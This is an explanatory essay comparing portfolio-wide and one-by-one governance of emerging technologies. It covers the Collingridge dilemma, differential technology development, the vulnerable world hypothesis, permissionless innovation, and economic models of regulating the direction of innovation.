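# Governing Emerging Technologies as a Portfolio or One by One

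## What is the difference between governing technologies together and regulating them one by one?

Technology governance covers the laws, public bodies, budgets and informal norms through which societies influence new technology. Most of it works one field at a time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the main law on industrial chemicals. Other countries divide the work similarly. Domain-specific rules are the laws and regulators that cover a single technology or sector.

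Portfolio governance means deliberately influencing the rate, order or direction of innovation across many technologies at once. A government that doubled all its research spending would be trying to change the rate, or how fast new technology arrives. If it moved existing research money from oil drilling to batteries, it would be trying to change the direction, or which kinds of technology arrive.

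In medicine, the FDA regulates products one by one, while a research funder such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) considers many possible treatments together. When a company seeks approval for a new antibiotic, the FDA examines the trial results and decides whether the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. It does not consider whether the company should have spent the money on a vaccine, or whether the country needs a dementia treatment more. The NIH has a fixed budget, so it compares antibiotics, vaccines and dementia research before there is a finished product. Any of them may fail, and funding one leaves less money for the others. The NIH can help create a drug, but it has no say in whether the drug may be sold. The FDA can keep a bad drug off the market, but it cannot approve one that nobody developed.

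In practice, regulating technologies one by one can also influence which ones get developed. An expensive approval process has the side effect of discouraging companies from working on some drugs, and some drug laws steer development on purpose. For example, the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 rewards companies that develop treatments for rare diseases. Portfolio governance differs in that someone weighs one field against another. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) made a similar distinction between "risk governance", which deals with hazards one at a time, and "innovation governance", which concerns where a technology is heading and what people end up using it for. It criticized a British commission's 2008 report on nanomaterials for discussing direction but then falling back on monitoring for risks in its recommendations.

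### Four meanings of "together"

People often mean different things by governing technologies together. The most modest version is looking across fields, through technology assessment or horizon scanning. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Both produce advice that nobody has to follow. The US Office of Technology Assessment, for example, advised Congress but had no power to regulate.

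Changing what gets funded is a stronger step. This includes research agendas, technology strategies and roadmaps, which the OECD's guide *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* counts among the instruments that steer innovation itself. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes, for AI policy, between funding, which enables things, and regulation in the usual sense, which restricts them. A funder can therefore change the order in which technologies arrive without forbidding any of them, as in differential technology development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies so that they come before dangerous ones.

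Governments and scientists can also adopt a moratorium, which suspends a defined kind of research or use until a set date or until some condition is met. According to Herzog and Parson's *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016), its designers must settle its scope, who adopts it and whom it binds, and what will end it. For example, in 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, adopted a non-binding decision that invited countries to consider prohibiting climate interventions that might affect biodiversity. According to SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria*, the decision exempted small, carefully regulated field experiments, and a country could lift the prohibition once it had adequate governance, a scientific justification and an account of the risks. A moratorium like this covers one line of research, so on its own it resembles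 a domain-specific rule. It becomes a tool of portfolio governance when its purpose is to control the order of development, halting one thing until another is ready.

The last meaning of governing technologies together is giving a single body authority over many fields. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes a mild version, because expertise in AI, blockchain and similar technologies is scarce and the same technical questions come up in every sector. One national technology regulator would offer voluntary checks of systems, and the regulators for finance, health or communications would decide where those checks become compulsory.

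A state can do any one of these without the others. Congress had an assessment office whose reports did not commit any research money. A science ministry can move billions between fields without systematic scanning. A combined regulator could license products in ten sectors without influencing what laboratories work on. Evidence that one of the four works is therefore only weak evidence that the others do.

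### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a problem for anyone trying to influence a technology early. A technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and hardest to change once they know them. By the time the harmful consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

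The car is a good example. Americans had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and nearly half a million by 1910. A legislator in 1900 could have redirected the industry easily, but would have had to foresee congestion, road deaths, sedentary habits and the amount of land cars would take up. By the time these effects were clear, countries had built roads, car parks and repair facilities for cars. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a case study from Australia's learned academies, calls this technological lock-in; Collingridge called it entrenchment.

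People are poor at predicting even a technology's basic purpose. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives the examples of nuclear power, which grew out of military work, and facial recognition, which authoritarian governments turned into a means of control. How long this uncertainty lasts depends on how people learn about the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper in economic theory, distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Delay helps if most learning happens by waiting, but if most of it happens by doing, holding the technology back also holds back the evidence about it.

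Collingridge concluded that governments should prefer technologies with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, rather than try to predict better. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise this cost, and he traced the results in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He advised keeping several options alive so that society never relies on one. This is a kind of portfolio thinking, since it means judging each technology against its alternatives. Genus and Stirling use it to criticise innovation policy that puts more effort into following the established path than into choosing a path. But they also read his work as an argument against governments picking winners and subsidising them, which makes it hard to use in support of a central body that steers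 research.

Some critics find the split between early and late too simple, because there is often a long middle period when designers still have choices and some effects are already visible.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which can happen even when legislators know what to write. It is easy to confuse with Collingridge's dilemma, which a legislature would face even if it could pass a law overnight, because it would not know what to write.

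Copyright is a standard example of how hard it is to write laws that anticipate new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts how the US Congress tried not to tie its 1976 rewrite of copyright law to particular devices, yet home video recorders and then digital streaming produced disputes that the drafters had not foreseen. Congress wrote a less flexible law on air pollution. The statute requires the EPA to revise its ozone limit periodically, but it linked the deadlines for cleaner air to the existing limit and made no allowance for a new one. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011) describes this case.

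Sometimes a new technology gets no law of its own. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recalled people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no law specific to it.

Regulation is slow partly because American agencies have to take a new rule through cost-benefit analysis, internal legal review and probably litigation. Dickinson reports that many agencies now avoid making rules at all. He proposes that legislatures write far fewer technology-specific laws and leave courts to apply the general law of negligence, fraud and defective products once someone has suffered harm.

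### Rules before and after use

That remedy relies on ex post rules, such as liability, recalls and withdrawal from sale, which apply after people have started using a technology. Ex ante rules, such as approval, safety standards and bans, apply beforehand. Economists long treated the two as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) use cutting down a tree in one's own yard as an example of a harm best left to lawsuits, since requiring a permit for every tree would be absurd. Their example for regulation is air pollution, since millions of victims cannot each sue. Yet governments often use both. A drug company has to test a medicine before the FDA will license it, and remains liable if the medicine later injures someone.

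Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether firms or regulators know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it caused, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer. Liability is therefore weak where the damage could exceed a company's assets, or where victims cannot trace an injury to its source.

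Kolstad and colleagues identified another weakness of liability. A firm chooses a level of precaution x, which costs C(x). Accidents cost A(x) on average, and A(x) falls as x rises. Society does best where C(x) + A(x) is lowest, but the firm minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where R(x) is the chance that a court will later find its precautions inadequate. Since R(x) is less than one, the firm discounts the harm. But extra care also lowers R(x), which gives the firm a second reason to be careful. The firm may therefore take too little precaution or too much, depending on how uncertain the legal standard is. That uncertainty tends to be greatest for new technologies (their example was genetic engineering). A safety standard can correct the error, but where liability also applies, regulators should set the standard lower than they would without liability.

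The choice between ex ante and ex post rules is separate from the choice between governing technologies together and governing them one by one. Drug approval is ex ante and domain-specific. Negligence law is ex post and applies to every technology, but it is not portfolio governance because nobody uses it to decide which technologies should come first.

### Four tests

Such different tools need common criteria for comparison. The test for timing is whether action came before harm or before the technology became entrenched. How early action must come depends less on the calendar than on how hard the technology will be to control later. For a fleet of reactors, that means acting before construction, while for a faulty toaster a recall may be soon enough. Even recalls can be slow. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains that the US consumer product regulator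 can generally order one only after a hearing, so it usually tries to negotiate a voluntary fix first.

A measure passes the effect test if it changed what people did. Its legal force is an unreliable guide to whether it passes. Stem cell scientists follow agreed standards partly because the top journals will not publish their work otherwise. But when Marchant and a colleague collected 634 non-binding programmes for AI, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised.

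Cost here means the benefits people lose or have to wait for. If a regulator takes two extra years to approve a good medicine, patients go without it for those two years. Dickinson expects approval requirements to burden newcomers and small experiments most, because established companies can absorb them.

Coverage is whether a measure caught what would otherwise have fallen between regulators. Every domain-specific law has limits on what it covers. The US Consumer Product Safety Act, as published on the government site govinfo, excludes tobacco and motor vehicles from its definition of a consumer product. Other agencies regulate those, but a product that fits no law's definition may have no regulator. Issues can also be missed. Marchant told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that governments have traditionally looked at safety and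 efficacy, which leaves out privacy, autonomy and human enhancement. Coverage is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computing and AI, which most sectors use.

A measure that does well on one test may do badly on another. Acting sooner, for example, improves timing but means acting on less knowledge, which raises the risk of blocking something useful.

### Why comparison is hard

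Advice and binding law do different jobs. An assessment office that correctly tells legislators a technology is harmless has done its work well, but nobody's behaviour changes. The office will therefore look worse than almost any regulator that can impose fines if both are judged by their effect on behaviour. *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (Marchant, 2020) also describes a mix of imperfect instruments that coexist and partly compete, which makes it hard to credit an outcome to any one of them.

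Dickinson writes that the history of technology is not "a record of disasters narrowly averted by preemptive legislation". He may be right about the printing press and the elevator, two of his cases, but the general claim is shaky because harms that a policy prevented leave no record. For the same reason, supporters of early control can credit almost any quiet decade to their policy. Lost benefits, such as a useful drug that a company abandoned in the laboratory, don't leave much trace either.

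The cases that scholars can study are also a skewed sample. Herzog and Parson found that no earlier study of moratoria drew on more than two cases. Their own study covers twelve adopted moratoria that caused significant debate and that other scholars had already written about, so it leaves out failed proposals and moratoria that caused little debate.

Finally, the choice of tests is a value judgement. Carvão and colleagues hold that no framework for evaluating policy is neutral, because somebody has to decide what to measure and how to weigh it. Timing, effect, cost and coverage mostly measure results. On Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge cared more about whether decisions stayed open and reversible and whether the people affected had a part in them. A government could do well on all four tests and still give those people no say.

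## What are the arguments for and against governing technologies together?

Supporters of portfolio governance argue that technologies change each other's risks, so the order in which they arrive affects how much harm they do. They add that regulators of single technologies do not control that order, but research funders, governments and some companies can influence it. Opponents accept parts of this argument but doubt that anyone knows enough to choose the order well, and many do not want anyone to have the power to choose it.

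### How one technology changes another's risks

In China's Warring States era, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter from the University of Oxford, Sandberg suggests this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to limit the harm from others.

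The modern idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002 he argued that governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, because at least one of many independent powers would break a ban. With self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. His proposal, differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes the passage in full and criticises it.

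Two decades later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) took climate policy as its model. Governments had promoted low-emission energy to reduce the harm from fossil fuels, and the paper proposed doing the same for other risks, such as those from synthetic biology. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but has the same content.

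Sandbrink and colleagues divide technologies into four categories. With coal power, for example, the plant is a risk-increasing technology. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it modifies the plant to do less harm. A sea wall is a defensive technology because it protects people from rising seas without changing the plant. Solar power is a substitute technology because it provides similar benefits at lower risk.

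Safety technologies often do little if they come late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that require a code to use the weapon. Sandberg notes that resentment in the armed forces delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

One objection is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen recalls that many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Vaccines can help an attacker who immunises his own side first. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligent AI among the technologies worth speeding up, arguing that a superintelligence could help control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects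 that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective.

Substitutes and defences also carry risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* identifies twelve risk trade-offs for each of solar energy, electric cars and energy-saving building retrofits. The forum essay *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of a large car, which protects its occupants partly by shifting danger onto people in smaller cars.

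Sandberg accepts that forecasts of this kind are often unreliable, but says some are easy, such as that solar power is roughly good and that a new toxin that persists in the environment is roughly bad. Prediction works better when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy released by nuclear fission, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. He thinks the approach is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies because they have too many indirect effects. The claim that technologies change each other's risks is therefore strong for a close pair, such as a virus and its vaccine, and much weaker for something as broad as computing.

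### Why the order matters

Europeans began long sea voyages centuries before anyone had a smallpox vaccine. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come second, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the Americas massive epidemics. This assumes Europeans would have shared the vaccine, but the example shows how the same two inventions, in the opposite order, could have led to a different history.

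A simple example shows the effect of timing. Suppose a risky technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and there is a 1% chance of disaster in each of those years. The chance of getting through all ten years safely is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance of a disaster is about 9.6%. If the gap is only five years, the chance of a disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

The result is the same whether researchers finish the defence five years sooner or the risky technology arrives five years later. Delaying both by five years does not help, because the gap is still ten years. Halving the speed of all research is worse, since it doubles the gap to twenty years and raises the chance of disaster to 18.2%. Bostrom therefore wanted to change the relative speed of technologies rather than slow all science. In one model, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*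 (2023), faster science even makes the world safer, because large organisations gain defensive capabilities before small groups gain dangerous ones.

Real hazards can change over time. If a slowdown cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.6% but stretches the gap to twenty years, the total risk rises to 11.3%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of AI development, shows the same effect when safety research is weak. The calculation also assumes that a defence eventually arrives. If it never does, a hazard of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster within a century, and a five-year delay only postpones the problem.

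### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Much of this work is motivated by the worry that there may be no adequate defence against some technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom credits luck rather than careful policy for the fact that nobody has drawn a black one.

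His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined history, a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Other scientists would have found it anyway, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

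Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

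Differential development can buy time in such a world, but Bostrom concedes that it is no solution where attack remains much easier than defence. His general remedies are global governance and extremely effective policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously, and estimates that it would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Some critics read this as a call for mass surveillance. A reader replying to the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom considers the case for such measures only as strong as the hypothesis is likely.

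People cannot sensibly choose the order of invention if the colour of each ball in the urn is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Supporters and opponents of portfolio governance disagree mainly about how informative that clue is in practice.

### Will someone invent it anyway?

Bostrom also proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. If that is right, a ban may look pointless.

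But an invention can be inevitable without having a fixed date. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg cites this as an example of inventions eventually being built, but he notes that craftsmen in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. The machine may therefore have been feasible for more than 160 years before it was built. Bostrom thinks delaying dangerous technologies is worthwhile even if they will all arrive eventually, because protections may be developed first or societies may become better at handling the dangers.

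Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans, since a lock on a house is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power made some types of reactor too expensive to develop, which stopped or greatly delayed them even though no law banned them.

Sandberg looked for patterns in many attempts to restrict technologies, none of which was completely effective. Bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning and the bans have held, apparently because demand is very low. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is easy to copy and send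 abroad.

The argument for delay is weakest in the most dangerous scenario, a weapon that anyone could make at home, because bans fail to stop that sort of technology.

### Who controls the order?

A regulator such as the FDA judges only what companies submit, and it cannot tell makers of DNA synthesis machines to wait until a vaccine is ready. Sector rules still influence the order in which technologies develop, without regulators choosing that order. For example, European restrictions on genetically modified crops strongly limited their development in Europe, but no one compared the crops with the alternatives. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* describes how reluctance to approve the crops has persisted as evidence about them has accumulated.

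Funders and governments have more room to choose. Sandberg's main example is solar power, which was expensive for decades, but persistent interest in improving it sustained its development. The price of panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. He thinks the more famous crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, are poor precedents because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in a military rivalry. Whether ordinary research funding can reliably change what scientists work on is a separate empirical question.

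Speeding up a technology has an advantage over slowing one down, because it does not need everyone to agree. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 65%. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective projects. If ten funders each independently have only a 30% chance of recognising a good vaccine proposal, the chance that at least one pays for it is 97%.

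Competition between states is also an obstacle to slowing a technology down. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes a long literature on how competition increases risk-taking, since each side fears that a rival will benefit by deploying first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) favours delaying several dangerous technologies together, partly because delaying only one would leave humanity exposed to the others, but accepts that countries may not manage to coordinate. Sandbrink and colleagues think delay is difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the field, and they describe their approach as a way to generate options for use alongside wider governance.

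### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that relies almost entirely on speeding technologies up. According to the d/acc research group, he introduced it in a November 2023 essay responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin summarises the idea as building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

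His example is an imagined pandemic in 2042 that ends within two months. Wastewater monitoring gives early warning, widespread air filtering slows the spread, pocket testers detect the virus in a breath, and anyone with a modern medical laboratory can make the vaccine from open instructions. Nobody has to close a laboratory or track citizens. Part of the appeal is that an investor or a charity can start such a project without waiting for a government. 80,000 Hours reported that the company builder Entrepreneur First launched a startup programme inspired by the idea.

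Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly over centralised control, because he thinks danger often comes from the centre. He points to government-funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and to the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks slowing technology is unstable, since whoever cheats gets ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build the defences, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work as well. Buterin accepted much of this. He would begin with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless several international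 bodies approve them every week. This would give those bodies considerable central power, although his philosophy favours decentralisation. To limit that power, he would make approval all-or-nothing, so that the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

### The case for permissionless innovation

The best-known opposing position is permissionless innovation. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, written at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, defines it as letting people experiment with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Under this approach, society can deal with other problems if they appear.

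Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he says requires inventors to prove that their products are harmless. Valdivia and Guston (2016) quote a less strict version, endorsed by a UNESCO ethics commission, which calls for action when a morally unacceptable harm is scientifically plausible but uncertain. Portfolio governance does not depend on either version. Thierer's arguments apply much more to delays and bans than to research funding, because a government that pays for a vaccine is not forbidding anything.

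His basic argument is that a planner has to judge a technology before anyone has used it, and even experts with strong incentives get this wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg tells this story even though it counts against his own side. Supporters can answer that the managers of a public research budget have to spend it on something, so they are already making guesses about the future. That justifies choosing between projects, but it does much less to justify forbidding one.

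If planners cannot foresee harms, people have to discover them through use. Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that "trial without error", or refusing to try anything until its results are known, is itself dangerous because existing hazards keep causing harm while safer replacements are delayed. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says a strict precautionary rule would have banned planes, trains and cars, all of which became safer through failure.

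Cars are also the standard example of a technology that became entrenched before people understood its harms, so the example supports both sides. Learning from mistakes works when the mistakes are survivable and reversible. The OECD recommends a middle course in which a technology expands gradually and regulators keep revising their rules as evidence comes in. The economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* also supports slow expansion, which gives people time to learn about harms and reduce them.

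Sector regulators also know their field, and the companies they regulate can challenge their decisions. An airline that disagrees with aviation officials can appeal, go to court or complain to the legislature. When a steering body wrongly neglects a line of research, there may be no company to appeal and no patient who knows what they have missed. But sector regulators' expertise can still mislead them. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* reports that three neonicotinoid insecticides were banned only after scientists and campaigners had exposed flaws in the accepted method of assessing risk.

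Central steering also gives interest groups something to fight over. Thierer argues that established companies exploit fears about new technologies to protect older ones, and quotes the congressman Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. That rule covered a single product, so capture can also happen when technologies are governed one by one, but a group that captures a body in charge of all research can block competitors in every field. Nielsen argues that even purely protective development shifts power towards technical experts, because it is based on the idea that the cure for technology is more technology.

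Delay can also do harm, and Thierer's allies give the example of dying cancer patients waiting for permission to try new drugs. The earlier calculation can include this harm. Suppose the risky technology would also save 10,000 lives a year. Delaying it by five years would lose 50,000 lives and lower the chance of disaster by 4.7 percentage points. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if the disaster would kill more than about 1.1 million people. If the true hazard is 0.1% a year instead of 1%, that threshold rises to about 10 million. Speeding up the defence by five years gives the same protection without losing those lives, although the money spent on this could have paid for something else.

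Later defenders have concentrated on AI. In R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer urges Congress to set a national policy before the American states produce a patchwork of laws. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, also prefers one federal baseline to 50 competing sets of rules. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer proposed suspending new AI rules for a time. This moratorium would restrict regulators instead of researchers, but it follows the familiar reasoning that people should wait until they know more before doing something that is hard to undo.

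Neither camp has an agreed definition of technological harm, as Thierer's side admits in Technology Liberation Front's *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017). Thierer does accept some precaution. Governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks early rules can make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A black ball would be catastrophic and irreversible, but it would seem neither immediate nor highly probable before it arrived. A 1% yearly risk would fail Thierer's test every year, yet add up to a 9.6% chance of disaster over ten years.

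## What do economic models say about slowing or redirecting innovation?

Thierer and Bostrom disagree partly about how much people can know about a technology before they use it. Economists have built that uncertainty into models in which researchers, companies and a regulator make choices and learn about the danger as they go. The numbers in these models are mostly illustrative, so a government cannot use them to decide how fast to let a technology spread. The models are more useful for finding which assumption a recommendation depends on.

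### Why markets may choose a poor direction

The chemist Thomas Midgley developed both leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The companies that sold them did not have to pay for the pollution, so they had no reason to look for cleaner products until governments intervened. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses Midgley's inventions to introduce the problem of harm to other people.

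Researchers may crowd into a leading technology even when it harms nobody. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) traced this to the difference between average and marginal returns, and Gans reproduces the effect. Suppose ten teams are working on a technology worth $200 million. Together they have a 50% chance of success, and an eleventh team would raise it to 52%. Two other teams are working on a rival technology worth $100 million. Together they have a 20% chance, and a third team would raise it to 26%.

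If the teams on each path share its prize equally, a new team can expect $9.5 million from joining the leader (52% of $200 million, divided by eleven) and $8.7 million from joining the rival. It will therefore join the leader, even though it adds only $4 million of expected value there, compared with $6 million on the rival path. Most of what it earns there comes out of the other teams' shares.

Gans also describes Bryan and Lemus's (2017) finding that, because being first is valuable, researchers race for whatever they can finish soon and neglect slower work that would lead to many later inventions.

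Once one technological path gets ahead, switching to another can be hard. Early heavy water reactors were cheaper to run than light water reactors and probably safer. But the US Navy developed the light water type for its submarines, and most companies then used it for power stations. These arguments give a government a reason to fund neglected paths, but it still has to work out which ones deserve more money.

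### When people can learn only through use

Gans's model has two competing versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B. A suits some sectors better, and B suits others. In each of two periods, researchers choose which version to work on, and a success raises that version's quality by one step. Firms then choose which version to use. Either version may turn out to be harmful, and learning about one gives no information about the other.

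In Gans's model, people can discover the harm only by using the technology. Gans assumes that if a version is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of sectors that use it. If half the sectors use it, for example, the chance is 50%.

If no harm appears, people become more confident that the technology is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Let m be the initial probability of harm and I the share of sectors using the technology. After a period without bad news, the probability of harm is

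m(1 − I) / [m(1 − I) + (1 − m)]

The top line is the probability that the technology is harmful but nobody has noticed yet. The bottom line adds the probability that it is safe. Suppose the initial probability of harm is 0.4:

| Share of sectors using the technology | Calculation | Probability of harm if no bad news arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Half | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) | 0.25 |
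| All | 0 / (0 + 0.6) | 0 |

A regulator who bans the technology therefore learns nothing during the ban. The zero in the last row is optimistic because it depends on the assumption that any harm appears within one period.

This way of learning can favour "doubling down" on a leading technology, even one that people know to be harmful. Suppose each step up in quality is worth 10 to a sector that the technology suits perfectly, and a harmful version does 15 in damage. The harmful version is not worth using after one step (10 − 15 = −5) but is worth using after two (20 − 15 = 5).

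Now suppose that only A advanced in the first period, every sector used it, and it proved harmful. A planner who wanted the best result for society would still put more than half the researchers on A. Another success with A would have a net value of 5. A success with B would take it up only one step, so it would be worth 10, less an expected damage of 6 (0.4 × 15), for a net value of 4. If B had only a 0.2 probability of being harmful, its net value would be 7 and the planner would favour B. In this example the planner's preference changes when B's probability of harm is one third.

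In the model, more research can make a harmful technology worthwhile only because the damage stays at 15 while the technology improves. If damage grows in proportion to quality, as it might with a weapon, more research cannot do this. Gans considers this possibility but does not make it the main case.

### Why liability can do better than a ban

Gans compares four ways of responding once A has proved harmful. A ban on research does worst, because firms keep using the existing version of A, which does more harm than good. A ban on use stops this and also sends researchers to B, since nobody can sell an improved A.

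A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as a ban on use. Firms stop using technology A at its present quality, but they would pay the tax and use it if research improved it enough, so some researchers may keep trying to improve it. However, the tax applies only to proven harm. Firms that use technology B pay nothing, although B may also be harmful, so too many firms use it.

Liability also makes these firms consider the risk, because they know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful. The regulator does not have to estimate the risk. In the model, liability therefore does at least as well as the tax.

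This ranking partly reflects the limits that Gans places on the regulator. Under certain assumptions about how research works, a tax on suspected as well as proven harm would produce the best possible outcome, but Gans thinks it may be politically difficult to tax a technology that nobody has used yet. Bans also look better if the damage is larger. If the damage were 25 instead of 15, even two steps of progress would not make A worth using.

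Liability also has weaknesses inside the model. A firm that gains 10 from using B can pay at most 10 of the 15 in damage. With a 0.4 probability of harm, it expects to pay 4 instead of 6, so it still takes too much risk. Liability can discourage useful research too. In a companion paper on the speed of AI adoption, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

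Gans also assumes that evidence of harm appears without anyone looking for it. In *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus model a company that can investigate possible harm before launch, but only by diverting resources from development. They find that rules that lead the regulator to make good decisions after launch can leave the company with no reason to investigate beforehand. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator will allow the product anyway, so evidence of harm can only bring a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator will ban the product unless the company proves how harmful it is, and if the company does, a maximum fine takes all the profit. Getting companies to investigate may mean accepting rules that are worse in other respects, such as lower fines.

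### When waiting also teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a case for slow adoption. In its model, an economy starts with an old, safe technology and can switch, one sector at a time, to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they made students learn less. The damage is proportional to the new technology's quality.

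In this model, people learn simply because time passes. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so each year without one lowers the probability that a disaster is coming. Twenty such years lower that probability from 0.4 to about 0.2, whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

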